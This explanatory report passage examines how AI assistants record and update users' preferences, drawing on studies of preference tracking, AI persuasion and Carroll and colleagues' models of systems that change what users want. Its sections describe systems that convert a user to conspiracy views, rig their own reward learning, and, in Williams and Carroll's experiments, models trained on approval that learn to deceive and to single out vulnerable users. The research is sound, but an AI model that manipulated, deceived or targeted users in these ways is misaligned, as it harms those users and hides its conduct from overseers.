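Suppose CORE assigns the former vegetarian from the earlier example an 80 per cent probability of being vegetarian, 15 per cent of eating meat and 5 per cent of "unknown". She then writes that she eats meat now, and this message scores 3 for eating meat and −1 for each of the other options, including "nothing to do with diet". The relevance is 0.98 and the ambiguity 0.16, so the message is clearly about diet and fairly clear in meaning. The conflict is 0.40, out of a maximum of 0.69 for complete disagreement.

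If CORE commits with a gate of 0.8, it multiplies the 15 per cent by e^2.4, or about 11, and the other two figures by e^−0.8, or about 0.45. It then rescales all three to add up to 100 per cent.

| Diet | Before | After one update, *g* = 0.8 | After one update, *g* = 0.3 | After two updates, *g* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian | 80% | 18% | 59% | 32% |
| Eats meat | 15% | 81% | 37% | 66% |
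| Unknown | 5% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

One statement is enough for the assistant to stop treating her as a vegetarian with the wider gate, but she has to repeat herself with the narrower one.

Under this rule, a system without such a decision can also go wrong because its updates accumulate. Each update adds *g* times the difference between two scores to the log odds. If the odds of vegetarian against meat-eater start at 80 to 15, the log odds are 1.67. If the system commits every message with a gate of 1, and each stray hint favours meat by only 0.2, nine such hints reverse the belief. An attacker can gradually shift a face template in much the same way.

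### Social pressure and real reversals

To test CORE, Zhang and colleagues built PERSIST, a benchmark of dialogues of about 13 turns. The early turns establish a preference, the middle turns add ambiguous or passing hints, and the last turns put pressure on the preference. The six kinds of pressure include appeals to authority or a relationship, claims that everyone else does otherwise, and false urgency. A model does well if it keeps the preference unless the dialogue gives good grounds for changing it.

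The researchers built CORE on a small language model with 3 billion parameters and compared it with other methods on the same model. The strongest competitor, RLPA, trains a model to keep its user profile up to date. CORE's replies followed the established preference in 80.8 per cent of cases, against 71.9 per cent for RLPA, and resisted unsupported pressure in 76.4 per cent, against 66.1 per cent. CORE scored highest under all six kinds of pressure. When a message conflicted with the record but was inconclusive, CORE wrongly committed it to the record about 11 per cent of the time. Without the step that chooses an action, such errors rose to 22.9 per cent.

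CORE was protected partly by having already learned the user's preference. When the pressure came before CORE had learned anything about the user, its rate of wrong commits was 20.9 per cent. It had no earlier belief to compare the pressure with, so it couldn't detect a conflict. The biometric equivalent is an impostor who turns up during enrolment.

A system can resist pressure simply by never updating its record of the user's preferences, so Zhang and colleagues also tested real reversals. When the user clearly stated a lasting change, CORE adopted the new preference in the first turn, ranking it highest with a probability of 0.58. That probability rose to 0.74 and then 0.82 as she confirmed it. When she was tentative at first, CORE switched one turn later, after she had confirmed the change. When she departed from a preference only for the current task, CORE didn't alter its lasting record.

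Slow changes over many separate conversations are harder to handle. Deferring doesn't save the evidence to any lasting store, so CORE can reconsider it only while the earlier exchange is still available to the model. If the former vegetarian never announces her change but asks for one chicken recipe a month, CORE could defer each time and lose the evidence before the next request, so that ten requests count for no more than one. *TransMem*, which waits until several candidate messages have accumulated, would at least have them together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious policy may delay adaptation when people express a change weakly. Their reversal tests cover clear statements within short dialogues, so how long that delay would be is unknown.

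### Training on every reply

The opposite approach has no separate decision to update. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, adjust the model's own weights after each exchange, using whatever the user says next. Suppose the user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains that she asked for one word. The system goes back over the answer and works out how likely the model would have been to write each token if it had known about the complaint. For the *i*-th token *y*ᵢ, with *x* as the conversation so far and *o* as the user's next message, the training signal is

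$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where π is the probability that the model gives to the token, and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. If the complaint lowers the probability of a word from 0.20 to 0.05, the signal is log(0.25), or about −1.39, and training makes the word less likely in future. A positive signal makes it more likely. When the next message has nothing to do with the answer, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model barely changes.

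The trained model adapts quickly. With a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, a judge preferred its replies to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon learned the opposite style. In another experiment, it learned three compatible preferences one after another without losing the earlier ones.

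Simulated users are close to ideal for such a system. They follow one profile until the experimenter changes it, and they respond to what the model wrote. Real people often take an answer and leave, or ask for something they want only once. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the model to rewrite an email in a formal tone, and the researchers expect the update to make the model more formal when it helps with her later work emails. That is welcome if she always writes formally at work, but if this email was going to a judge and her other emails go to close colleagues, the system would wrongly make those formal too.

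The signal measures how much a message should have changed the last answer, but the formula doesn't represent whether the user will want the same thing next month. CORE would have to choose whether to commit, defer or ignore the request for a formal email. This method changes the weights in response to the request, and only later messages can change them back. Kleine Buening and colleagues say their method doesn't by itself separate benign signals from hostile ones, and that users could exploit it to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that interprets the feedback.

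### Missed changes and absorbed errors

Most of these systems miss real change, as a fixed biometric template does. The models in *HorizonBench* failed to draw conclusions from life events, Mem0 kept expired interests, and the models that Dey and colleagues tested also missed changes. Continual training is prone by design to the opposite mistake. It follows a reversal within a few hundred exchanges, but it would also follow a passing mood or someone else's request if the messages were consistent enough.

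Zhang and colleagues measured how often CORE makes each mistake, using measures roughly equivalent to the two update error rates from the typing experiments. CORE failed to revise its belief correctly on about 28 per cent of the turns that called for a change, and it accepted about 11 per cent of the unsupported conflicts. Its error rate is higher when change is called for, but which mistake it makes more often depends on how common real change is.

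As an illustration, suppose that 8 of every 100 messages that conflict with the record reflect a lasting change. This is close to the one in thirteen from the human study, although that rate is for preferences after life events, not messages. The table compares CORE with a system that never updates and one that accepts everything.

| Policy | Real changes missed, if 8 in 100 are real | False changes absorbed | Real changes missed, if 50 in 100 are real | False changes absorbed |
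|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 8 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| CORE's measured rates | 2 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

When real change is rare, even this cautious system accepts about five false changes for every real one it misses. When half of the conflicts reflect real changes, it misses more than twice as many real changes as it accepts false ones. A benchmark in which most questions involve a changed preference will therefore favour systems that update readily, but those systems could fill a real user's record with things she never meant to last.

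## When a system causes the preference change it observes

In the examples so far, the user changed for reasons outside the system, such as a fire, a breakup or a new job. An assistant can also cause the change, whereas a phone's template doesn't alter its owner's face. The assistant uses a stored record to choose what the user reads, hears or cooks next. Those experiences alter her taste, which the assistant then adds to the record.

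Suppose a cooking assistant wrongly records that a new user likes very hot food. On a scale from mild to hot, her taste is at 0 and the record is at 1. Each week the assistant suggests dishes as hot as the record indicates, and she rates them. The assistant uses her ratings to move the record a fifth of the way toward her taste. But she also gets used to the heat, so her taste moves a tenth of the way toward the record.

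| Week | Record, if her taste never changes | Record, if her taste adapts | Her taste, if it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

By week 30 the record is accurate whether or not she adapts, but if she does, her taste has moved a third of the way toward the record's original mistaken value. The gap between record and taste also closes faster when she adapts, falling to 0.17 after five weeks, compared with 0.33 if her taste had stayed the same. A developer who tested the assistant only on how well it predicts her ratings would see better results because the assistant had changed her taste.

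The rates are made up, and nothing in this loop rewards the assistant for changing her. An incentive to change the user can appear once developers train a system to score well with that user over time.

### A model in which the user's standards change

Researchers often describe such training with a Markov decision process, in which a system chooses actions, the world changes in response, and a fixed reward function scores each step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward function change along with the user. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

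$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

- *S* is the set of possible states of the outside world, and *A* is the set of actions open to the system.
- Θ is the set of possible states of the user's mind. A single one, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score she gives, in state of mind θ, when action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′.
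- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability of each next state of the world and of her mind, given the current ones and the system's action.

The important term is *a*ₜ in the last line, because it lets the system's action affect what the user wants next. The update formula behind *HabitusMem* has no such term.

To say that a system influenced someone, one has to compare her with how she would have turned out otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of doing nothing, π<sub>noop</sub>, as the baseline. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let ξ<sup>θ</sup> be the sequence of the user's states of mind over time. A policy π influences her if it changes how likely the possible sequences are:

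$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an *incentive* to influence the user if every optimal policy under that objective influences her. If even one optimal policy leaves her development unchanged, the objective creates no incentive in this sense.

The definition is deliberately broad. It covers accidental side effects and the influence of a good maths teacher as well as a swindler's, without distinguishing legitimate influence from illegitimate. The baseline is also hard to define in practice, because an assistant must respond to a question somehow, and even a refusal may affect the user. For a news recommender, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, but admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

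### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In their main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist in one step, and doing nothing lets him return to his original views. His score for each action depends on which views he holds at the time.

| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
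|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

One plausible objective is to serve Bob as he is at each moment. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The changing subscript on θ means that each step is scored according to Bob's state of mind at that step. *H* is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up the scores. A recommender trained to maximise total clicks has roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's state of mind when she clicks.

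Doing nothing for *H* steps yields 10*H*. Showing conspiracy theories at every step yields −100 at the first step, while Bob still has his original views, and 100 at each of the remaining *H* − 1 steps, for a total of 100*H* − 200.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

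Over any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Over ten steps, this policy earns 800, but it is worth −1,000 by Bob's original standards.

The objective adds up scores from different versions of Bob as if they were in the same units, which is doubtful. Someone could object that the example depends on the numbers chosen. If Bob would truly hate to become a conspiracy theorist, his original score for it should be far below −100, and lower still when more of his future is at stake. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to protect his new outlook, and the scores would keep escalating without end.

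### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove the incentive

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified world with no randomness, where the user has only two possible states of mind and can't go back once she has changed. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes her.

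Changing her preferences lowers the system's score once, but raises its score at every later step. If the change loses *C* points and each later step scores *g* points more, the system recovers the loss after about *C*/*g* steps. Even with a loss of 1,000 and a gain of 1 per step, an assistant used daily for three years would end up with a higher total score.

The theorem applies only where changed users are easier to satisfy. It also concerns the best possible policy, which a real system may never find. Still, a shorter horizon looks like an easy precaution, because a system that optimizes over only the next two steps has no incentive to convert Bob.

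Clickbait is their example of why this isn't enough. Suppose, using made-up scores, that a trusting reader gives ordinary news 5 and clickbait 8. Once she falls for clickbait, she loses trust and from then on gives news 2 and clickbait 1. A system that plans one step ahead shows clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. One that plans two steps ahead shows news first, because news followed by clickbait totals 13, while clickbait followed by news totals 10. If it makes a new two-step plan before every choice, it keeps putting off the clickbait and never shows it.

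According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube tried longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and the test succeeded. But a longer horizon also lets a system learn slower kinds of influence, such as building an addictive habit, that a system with a short horizon would never learn. There may be no safe length in between. In one example they constructed, influencing the user gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the user alone gives 1 at every step. Influence gives the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

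### How far conversation can shift people

All of these examples assume that a system can change its user. The strongest evidence for this comes from experiments on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human experts argue with members of the public about British policy questions. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the changes with those after a chat on a neutral topic.

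The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had paid time to research them. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on average, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, and AI moved it 5.9 points more than they did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

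AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only matched debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their views, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

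The researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An assistant that recorded its user's opinion straight after such a conversation would therefore store a change that mostly faded within the year.

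These were paid conversations in which the AI had instructions to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

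| | Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The 1-point figure is not distinguishable from zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.6 to 3.7. One reason for the small effect is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform. Even for people who did hear the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention in a conversation about something else is probably a weak form of persuasion.

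The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while many covert mentions were weeks old when their effect was measured. But timing doesn't explain most of the difference. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations, less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36.

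Participants who used the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed users harder might persuade more of them, but its influence would also be easier to detect.

The results may not carry over to the everyday preferences an assistant stores. Basic income seldom comes up, but an assistant that drafts someone's emails could affect her writing style every day. The hidden instruction was also mild, and the researchers hadn't trained the models to be more persuasive.

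This trial also does not fully match the definition of influence, because the comparison group used a chatbot too. It therefore measured the effect of the hidden instruction, not the effect of having an assistant. If eight weeks with any chatbot changed how people think or write, both groups would have changed alike, and comparing them would not show the change.

Neither experiment measured lasting values. A person may change her mind about basic income because she learned something about its cost, and still care as much as before about poverty and fairness.

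### Training on the user's approval

In the persuasion experiments, people told the AI what to argue. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) tested whether manipulation could develop without such an instruction. They trained language models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and used simulated users' approval as the reward. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good feedback.

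Even when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and treated everyone else properly. This makes the behaviour hard to find, since a random check of 50 users would have a 36 per cent chance of including none of the vulnerable ones. A detailed user model could make such targeting easier, because the information that helps an assistant suit its user may also reveal what she is susceptible to.

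Because the researchers simulated the users, the experiment provides evidence about what training on approval can teach a model, but little about how real people respond. Approval is also different from a changed preference, since flattery might earn a good rating from someone whose tastes and values stay the same.

For recommenders, the evidence is weaker than the theory. Carroll and colleagues cite simulations of preference change, but they consider it an open question whether current recommenders have learned to influence users in harmful ways over the long term. YouTube's test used a real product but measured engagement, and people can click less on misleading headlines without changing what they value. Clicks also depend on what the platform shows, which is also a problem with the data in *PersonaMem-v3*. A trial with a comparison group could separate a change in the user from a change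 in her feed if it measured people's preferences outside the platform as well as their clicks on it.

### Learning that the system can't steer

One proposed remedy is to ensure that the system doesn't benefit from changing the user. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a learning process as uninfluenceable if the system's actions can only provide evidence about the goal it is trying to discover, and can't change that goal.

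Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent. Being a banker earns 10 and being a doctor earns 1. If both parents are sure to give the same answer, asking either reveals a fact the child can't alter. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who knows this can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. They call such a process riggable.

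An assistant could rig its learning in a similar way. Suppose a user who is trying to save money wants strict budget reminders when she plans her week on Sunday, but none when she is out on Friday night. If the assistant earns higher ratings when it sends no reminders, it gains by asking her on Friday whether she wants them.

Formally, let μ be one possible way the world might be, including the facts about the user, and let *h* be the history of what the system has done and seen. Learning is uninfluenceable if the probability that the system gives to each goal *R* has the form

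$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The first factor gives the right goal for each possible world. The history enters only through the second factor, as evidence about which world is real.

A weaker condition is that the system's actions don't change the *average* goal it expects to end up with. Armstrong and colleagues show with a chess example that this is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the system plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals, so that its goal will be for the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the average is unchanged. But the system gains by swapping, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

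In a simulation of the career example on a small grid, the system had to walk to a parent to ask. When both parents would have said "doctor", it avoided them and went straight to the banker's money. Without an answer, it valued the money at half of 10, minus a small penalty for moving, so its expected score was 4.9. It scored −0.1 by the goal the parents would have given it. An assistant with this flaw would not ask its user a question if the likely answer would make her harder to please.

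### Two ways to build it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. In one, direct learning, the system treats the user's real goal as a hidden fact and everything she says as evidence about it. If the system has just flattered her, it should give little weight to her five-star rating.

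This works only if the designers can specify how likely she is to give each response, for every goal she might have and every way the system might treat her, including manipulation. The system can't check these assumptions against data, because it never observes her real goal. Designers often assume that people respond roughly rationally to get what they want, which poorly describes someone who has been deceived. If the assumptions are wrong, the system may treat a sincere correction as uninformative.

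The other method relies on what the user would have wanted if the system had behaved differently. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a system told to pursue whatever goal someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now. The system can write its own goal and put it in the envelope. If it is instead told to pursue the goal that people *would have written* if they had never switched it on, a forged note is useless because it is no evidence of what they would have written.

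Everitt and colleagues replace "never switched on" with a fixed safe policy, which designers choose because it should affect the user very little. The system predicts what goal the user would have expressed under that policy and pursues it. Left alone, Bob would have kept his original views, by which every conspiracy theory scores −100, so the system's best policy is to do nothing. An anchor, an early copy of the user model kept unchanged, serves a similar purpose, but unlike the counterfactual method it can't follow changes that would have happened anyway, such as those that come with age or a new job.

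Even perfect uninfluenceable learning would leave two problems. Everitt and colleagues note that a system may still benefit from learning faster, possibly by unwelcome means such as interrogating the user. The system could also still influence the user as a side effect, because uninfluenceable learning ensures only that it can't make its task easier by changing the goal it infers.

### Preferences that form through the interaction

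Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. But users expect to be able to correct an assistant at any time. To make the assistant's learning uninfluenceable, its designers would have to decide in advance which of a user's corrections count as evidence of what she really wants.

They would also have to predict what a particular person would have wanted without the assistant. A trial can estimate this for a group, as Velez and colleagues did for views on basic income, but nobody can observe what a user who has relied on an assistant for three years would have wanted without it.

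A more basic difficulty is that some good preferences exist only because of the interaction. Suppose a user asks for music she has never tried. The assistant suggests guitar music from Mali, and two years later it is her favorite. Without the assistant she would never have heard it, so a system that follows her counterfactual preferences would have no reason to play it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that both methods can ignore real updates from the user. The formal definition has trouble here too, because it requires a fact about her goal that doesn't depend on how the conversation goes. If people partly construct their preferences when someone asks about them, as Slovic found, there may sometimes be no such fact.

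Designers could choose a more active safe policy that introduces people to new music as a knowledgeable friend would. Her love of Malian guitar would then count, because she would probably have acquired it under that policy too. But any other taste the policy tends to produce would also count, including a taste for whatever the company sells.

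## Which of a person's successive preferences should count

A face scanner has one correct target, its owner's current face, even when that face no longer matches her old photograph. The right target for an assistant is less obvious. Even if an assistant could track every change in its user's preferences without error and knew how each of its actions would affect them, it would still need a rule for whose judgement to follow when her earlier, present and later selves disagree.

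Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every state of mind the user could reach. Bob is one example, because his original self never wants to see conspiracy theories and the conspiracy theorist he can become always does. Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time objective, which led to his conversion, with seven others. Most of them add up scores in the same way and differ only in the state of mind, θ′, that supplies the scores:

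$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta'}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

### Serving the person who enrolled

The initial objective sets θ′ to θ₀, the user's state of mind at the start. It corresponds to a fixed biometric template. A system with this objective should gain nothing by changing her preferences, because the objective ignores later changes. Developers come close to this objective when they learn a personal reward model once and then use it to train an assistant over long simulated conversations. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot goes on encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

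When a person has changed too much to match a fixed biometric template, the system rejects them, so they notice and enrol again. An assistant with a fixed record of its user's preferences can instead change those preferences back to match the record. This entrenchment of preferences recorded at one time is called lock-in, a term from debates about whether advanced AI might freeze the values of whole societies. Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and he later recovers his original views. If policies are scored by the preferences the system first learned, the best policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist again.

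Relearning a user's preferences at intervals may not help, because someone whom the system has kept in one state of mind may ask to stay there. In the cooking example, suppose the assistant fixes its record at 1, for very hot food, and asks the user again every six months. Her taste has dropped to 0, but each week of hot dishes moves it a tenth of the way back toward the record. After 26 weeks it has reached 1 − 0.9²⁶, or about 0.94, so she truthfully reports that she likes very hot food, and the assistant renews the old record. If it had asked after one week, she would have reported 0.1. Re-enrolment works against lock-in only if it happens before the system restores the old preference.

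### The man who wanted to be a poet

Acting on a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step of that life at −10.

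The remaining numbers are made up. Derek scores a step as a poet at 10 while he still has the ambition. He scores a step without poetry at 0, whatever his state of mind. If the assistant encourages him at one step, he is a poet at the next. If it leaves him alone, he drops poetry and the ambition returns.

| Assistant's policy over ten steps | Scored by Derek at the start | Scored by Derek at each step | Scored by Derek at the end |
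|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him throughout | 90 | −90 | −90 |
| Encourage him, but stop at the last step | 90 | −90 | 90 |

Under the initial objective, encouraging him is best. The assistant changes what he wants and keeps him unhappy for nine steps out of ten, for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. This objective puts no limit on how unhappy he can be, since the initial score would still be 90 if his misery were −1,000 a step.

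The later Derek no longer wants to be a poet at all, so he isn't like the people who keep to hard vocations without regretting them. That weakens a possible defense of the assistant, which is that Derek said he wanted this life even if it made him unhappy.

### Judging afterwards, or one step at a time

The final objective sets θ′ to the user's state of mind at the end, on the grounds that people often judge best in hindsight. The standard way of training language models on human ratings resembles it, because people rate a reply after reading it. The weakness of this objective is that it ignores the user's earlier preferences. With Bob, it rewards manipulation even over a single step, because he scores that step 100 in hindsight if the system converts him, while an unconverted Bob would have scored doing nothing at 10. With Derek, the best policy under this objective is the odd one in the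 table's last row, where the assistant keeps him at poetry until the final step and then lets him go, so that once his ambition is restored, he approves of the years he hated.

The myopic objective counts only the next step, scored by the user's current preferences, so it gives the system no incentive to influence her future preferences for later gain. But some influence, such as clickbait, raises the score immediately, and a system that can't plan beyond its next reply would be a poor language tutor. The objective also doesn't help Bob once he has been converted, because at every step he asks for more of the same.

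### What would have happened anyway

The natural-shift objective takes its scores from the states of mind the user would have had if the system had done nothing. Changes that would have happened anyway still count, so it avoids the simplest kind of lock-in. But it gives up the chance to help her develop in ways she wouldn't have managed alone. It also gives the wrong answer for Derek. He would have kept his ambition if left alone, so his natural-shift scores match his initial ones and again favour pushing him into poetry.

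The constrained objective rules out influence. The system may consider only policies under which the user's state of mind develops exactly as it would without the system, and among these it picks the one that serves her best from moment to moment. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing. A maths tutor could hardly meet the condition, because lessons that lead a pupil to enjoy algebra change the pupil's state of mind.

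### One chosen self, or a veto for every self

Designers could instead treat the preferences a person has in one state of mind as the right ones and score everything by them, an approach Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward. The user may never actually reach that state of mind. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should follow what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". The objective is harmless if the designers choose the right preferences, but the scores don't show which preferences are right.

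Carroll and colleagues demonstrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired she hates being nudged, but a nudge makes her energetic, and then she wants more of them. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that receives only the scores and the effects of each action has to treat them alike. To distinguish them, a designer needs more information, such as how the change came about or what Diana thinks of it on reflection.

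The last objective avoids choosing between selves by giving each one a veto. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if every state of mind the user could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here *EU*<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total score by the standards of θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 with both a user's present and later selves. Cooking lessons score 2 and 9, and reminders to call friends score 3 and 4. Both pass, and the rule allows either. Strict diet coaching scores −5 and 20, so it fails despite the high later score.

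Unlike the constrained objective, this one permits influence that every self welcomes. Its drawback is that it makes the system cautious, because a single self can block any action it objects to. Even selves that only manipulation could produce have this veto. If original Bob would enjoy a better news service but converted Bob would hate it, the system can't offer it, even though Bob may never be converted.

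The table compares the best policies for Bob when he holds his original views, for Derek, and for the reader in the earlier clickbait example who still trusts the site.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek | Trusting reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The user at the start | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Final | The user at the end | Convert | Encourage, then stop | News |
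| Myopic | The present user, for one step | Leave alone | May encourage | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | The user as she would have been | Leave alone | Encourage | Clickbait |
| Constrained | The user at each step, uninfluenced | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Privileged | One chosen self | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every reachable self | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

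The two objectives that get all three cases right do so largely through inaction. The cases are tiny invented examples, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no objective is correct in general, but they take some comfort in people's ability to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

### Parfit on desires that have gone

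The poet example originated in Parfit's account of his own life in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). From the age of 7 until he was 24, he wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. He then lost the desire, though he never came to hate poetry or think it less worthwhile. He asks whether his former desire still gives him a reason to write poems.

He argues against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to all her desires, whenever she has them. That view assumes that a reason keeps its force over time. If so, seventeen years of wanting to be a poet should still count for a good deal, which most people find hard to believe. The view's defenders could say that past desires don't count, but then they would be admitting that timing matters, and would need another argument for giving future desires the same weight as present ones.

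Some past desires don't raise the problem, because they are conditional on the person still having them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to only if she still feels like it then. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines working and paying for fifty years to help save Venice, wanting the city saved whether or not he goes on caring, and then losing interest. An assistant's record of a preferred airline seat can lapse like the desire to swim, while a record of a cause the user has supported for decades is more like the desire to save Venice.

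Desires that rest on values need different treatment. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who prizes spontaneity and risk but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Equal weighting would require him to count values he now thinks worthless as much as those he thinks justified. Parfit calls this clearly irrational, because people have to act on what they now believe is better justified. If they expect a particular change of mind and believe it will be an improvement, they have in effect already changed their minds.

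The strongest reply is that this is arrogant, because the young man has no special reason to think that he is right at 25 and wrong at 45. Parfit takes this seriously but answers that the same doubt would apply to the young man's confidence in his own values over other people's. It would then support giving weight to everyone who is equally likely to be right, not just to his later self.

An assistant can weigh the young man's two outlooks without holding either, so Parfit's argument about acting on one's own convictions doesn't transfer directly. Elsewhere in the book, he says that when we judge what is best for another person, we should give equal weight to all parts of her life. We may still think it wrong to override her present desires, because that would infringe her autonomy. An assistant can give the same reason for obeying its user's present wishes, even when it doubts they are good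 for her.

### Bykvist on lives not led

Some choices determine what a person will later prefer. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if she marries and prefer being married if she stays single. Asking her later which life is better won't help, because she will prefer whichever life she isn't leading.

Bykvist shows that two attractive principles can contradict each other. The first is that a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it. The second is that life A is better for her than life B if she would prefer A to B whichever she led. He uses a grid of numbers, where a positive number means that she favours a life and zero means that she is indifferent to it. This report applies the numbers to two careers he mentions, Swedish folk fiddler and Oxford philosopher.

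| | Attitude to life as a fiddler | Attitude to life at Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| If she becomes a fiddler | 0 | −2 |
| If she goes to Oxford | 8 | 6 |

She would prefer fiddling whichever life she led, so by the second principle it is the better life. But she would be indifferent to her life as a fiddler and pleased with her life at Oxford, so by the first principle only the Oxford life is good for her. A life that isn't good for her can't be better than one that is, so the two principles conflict.

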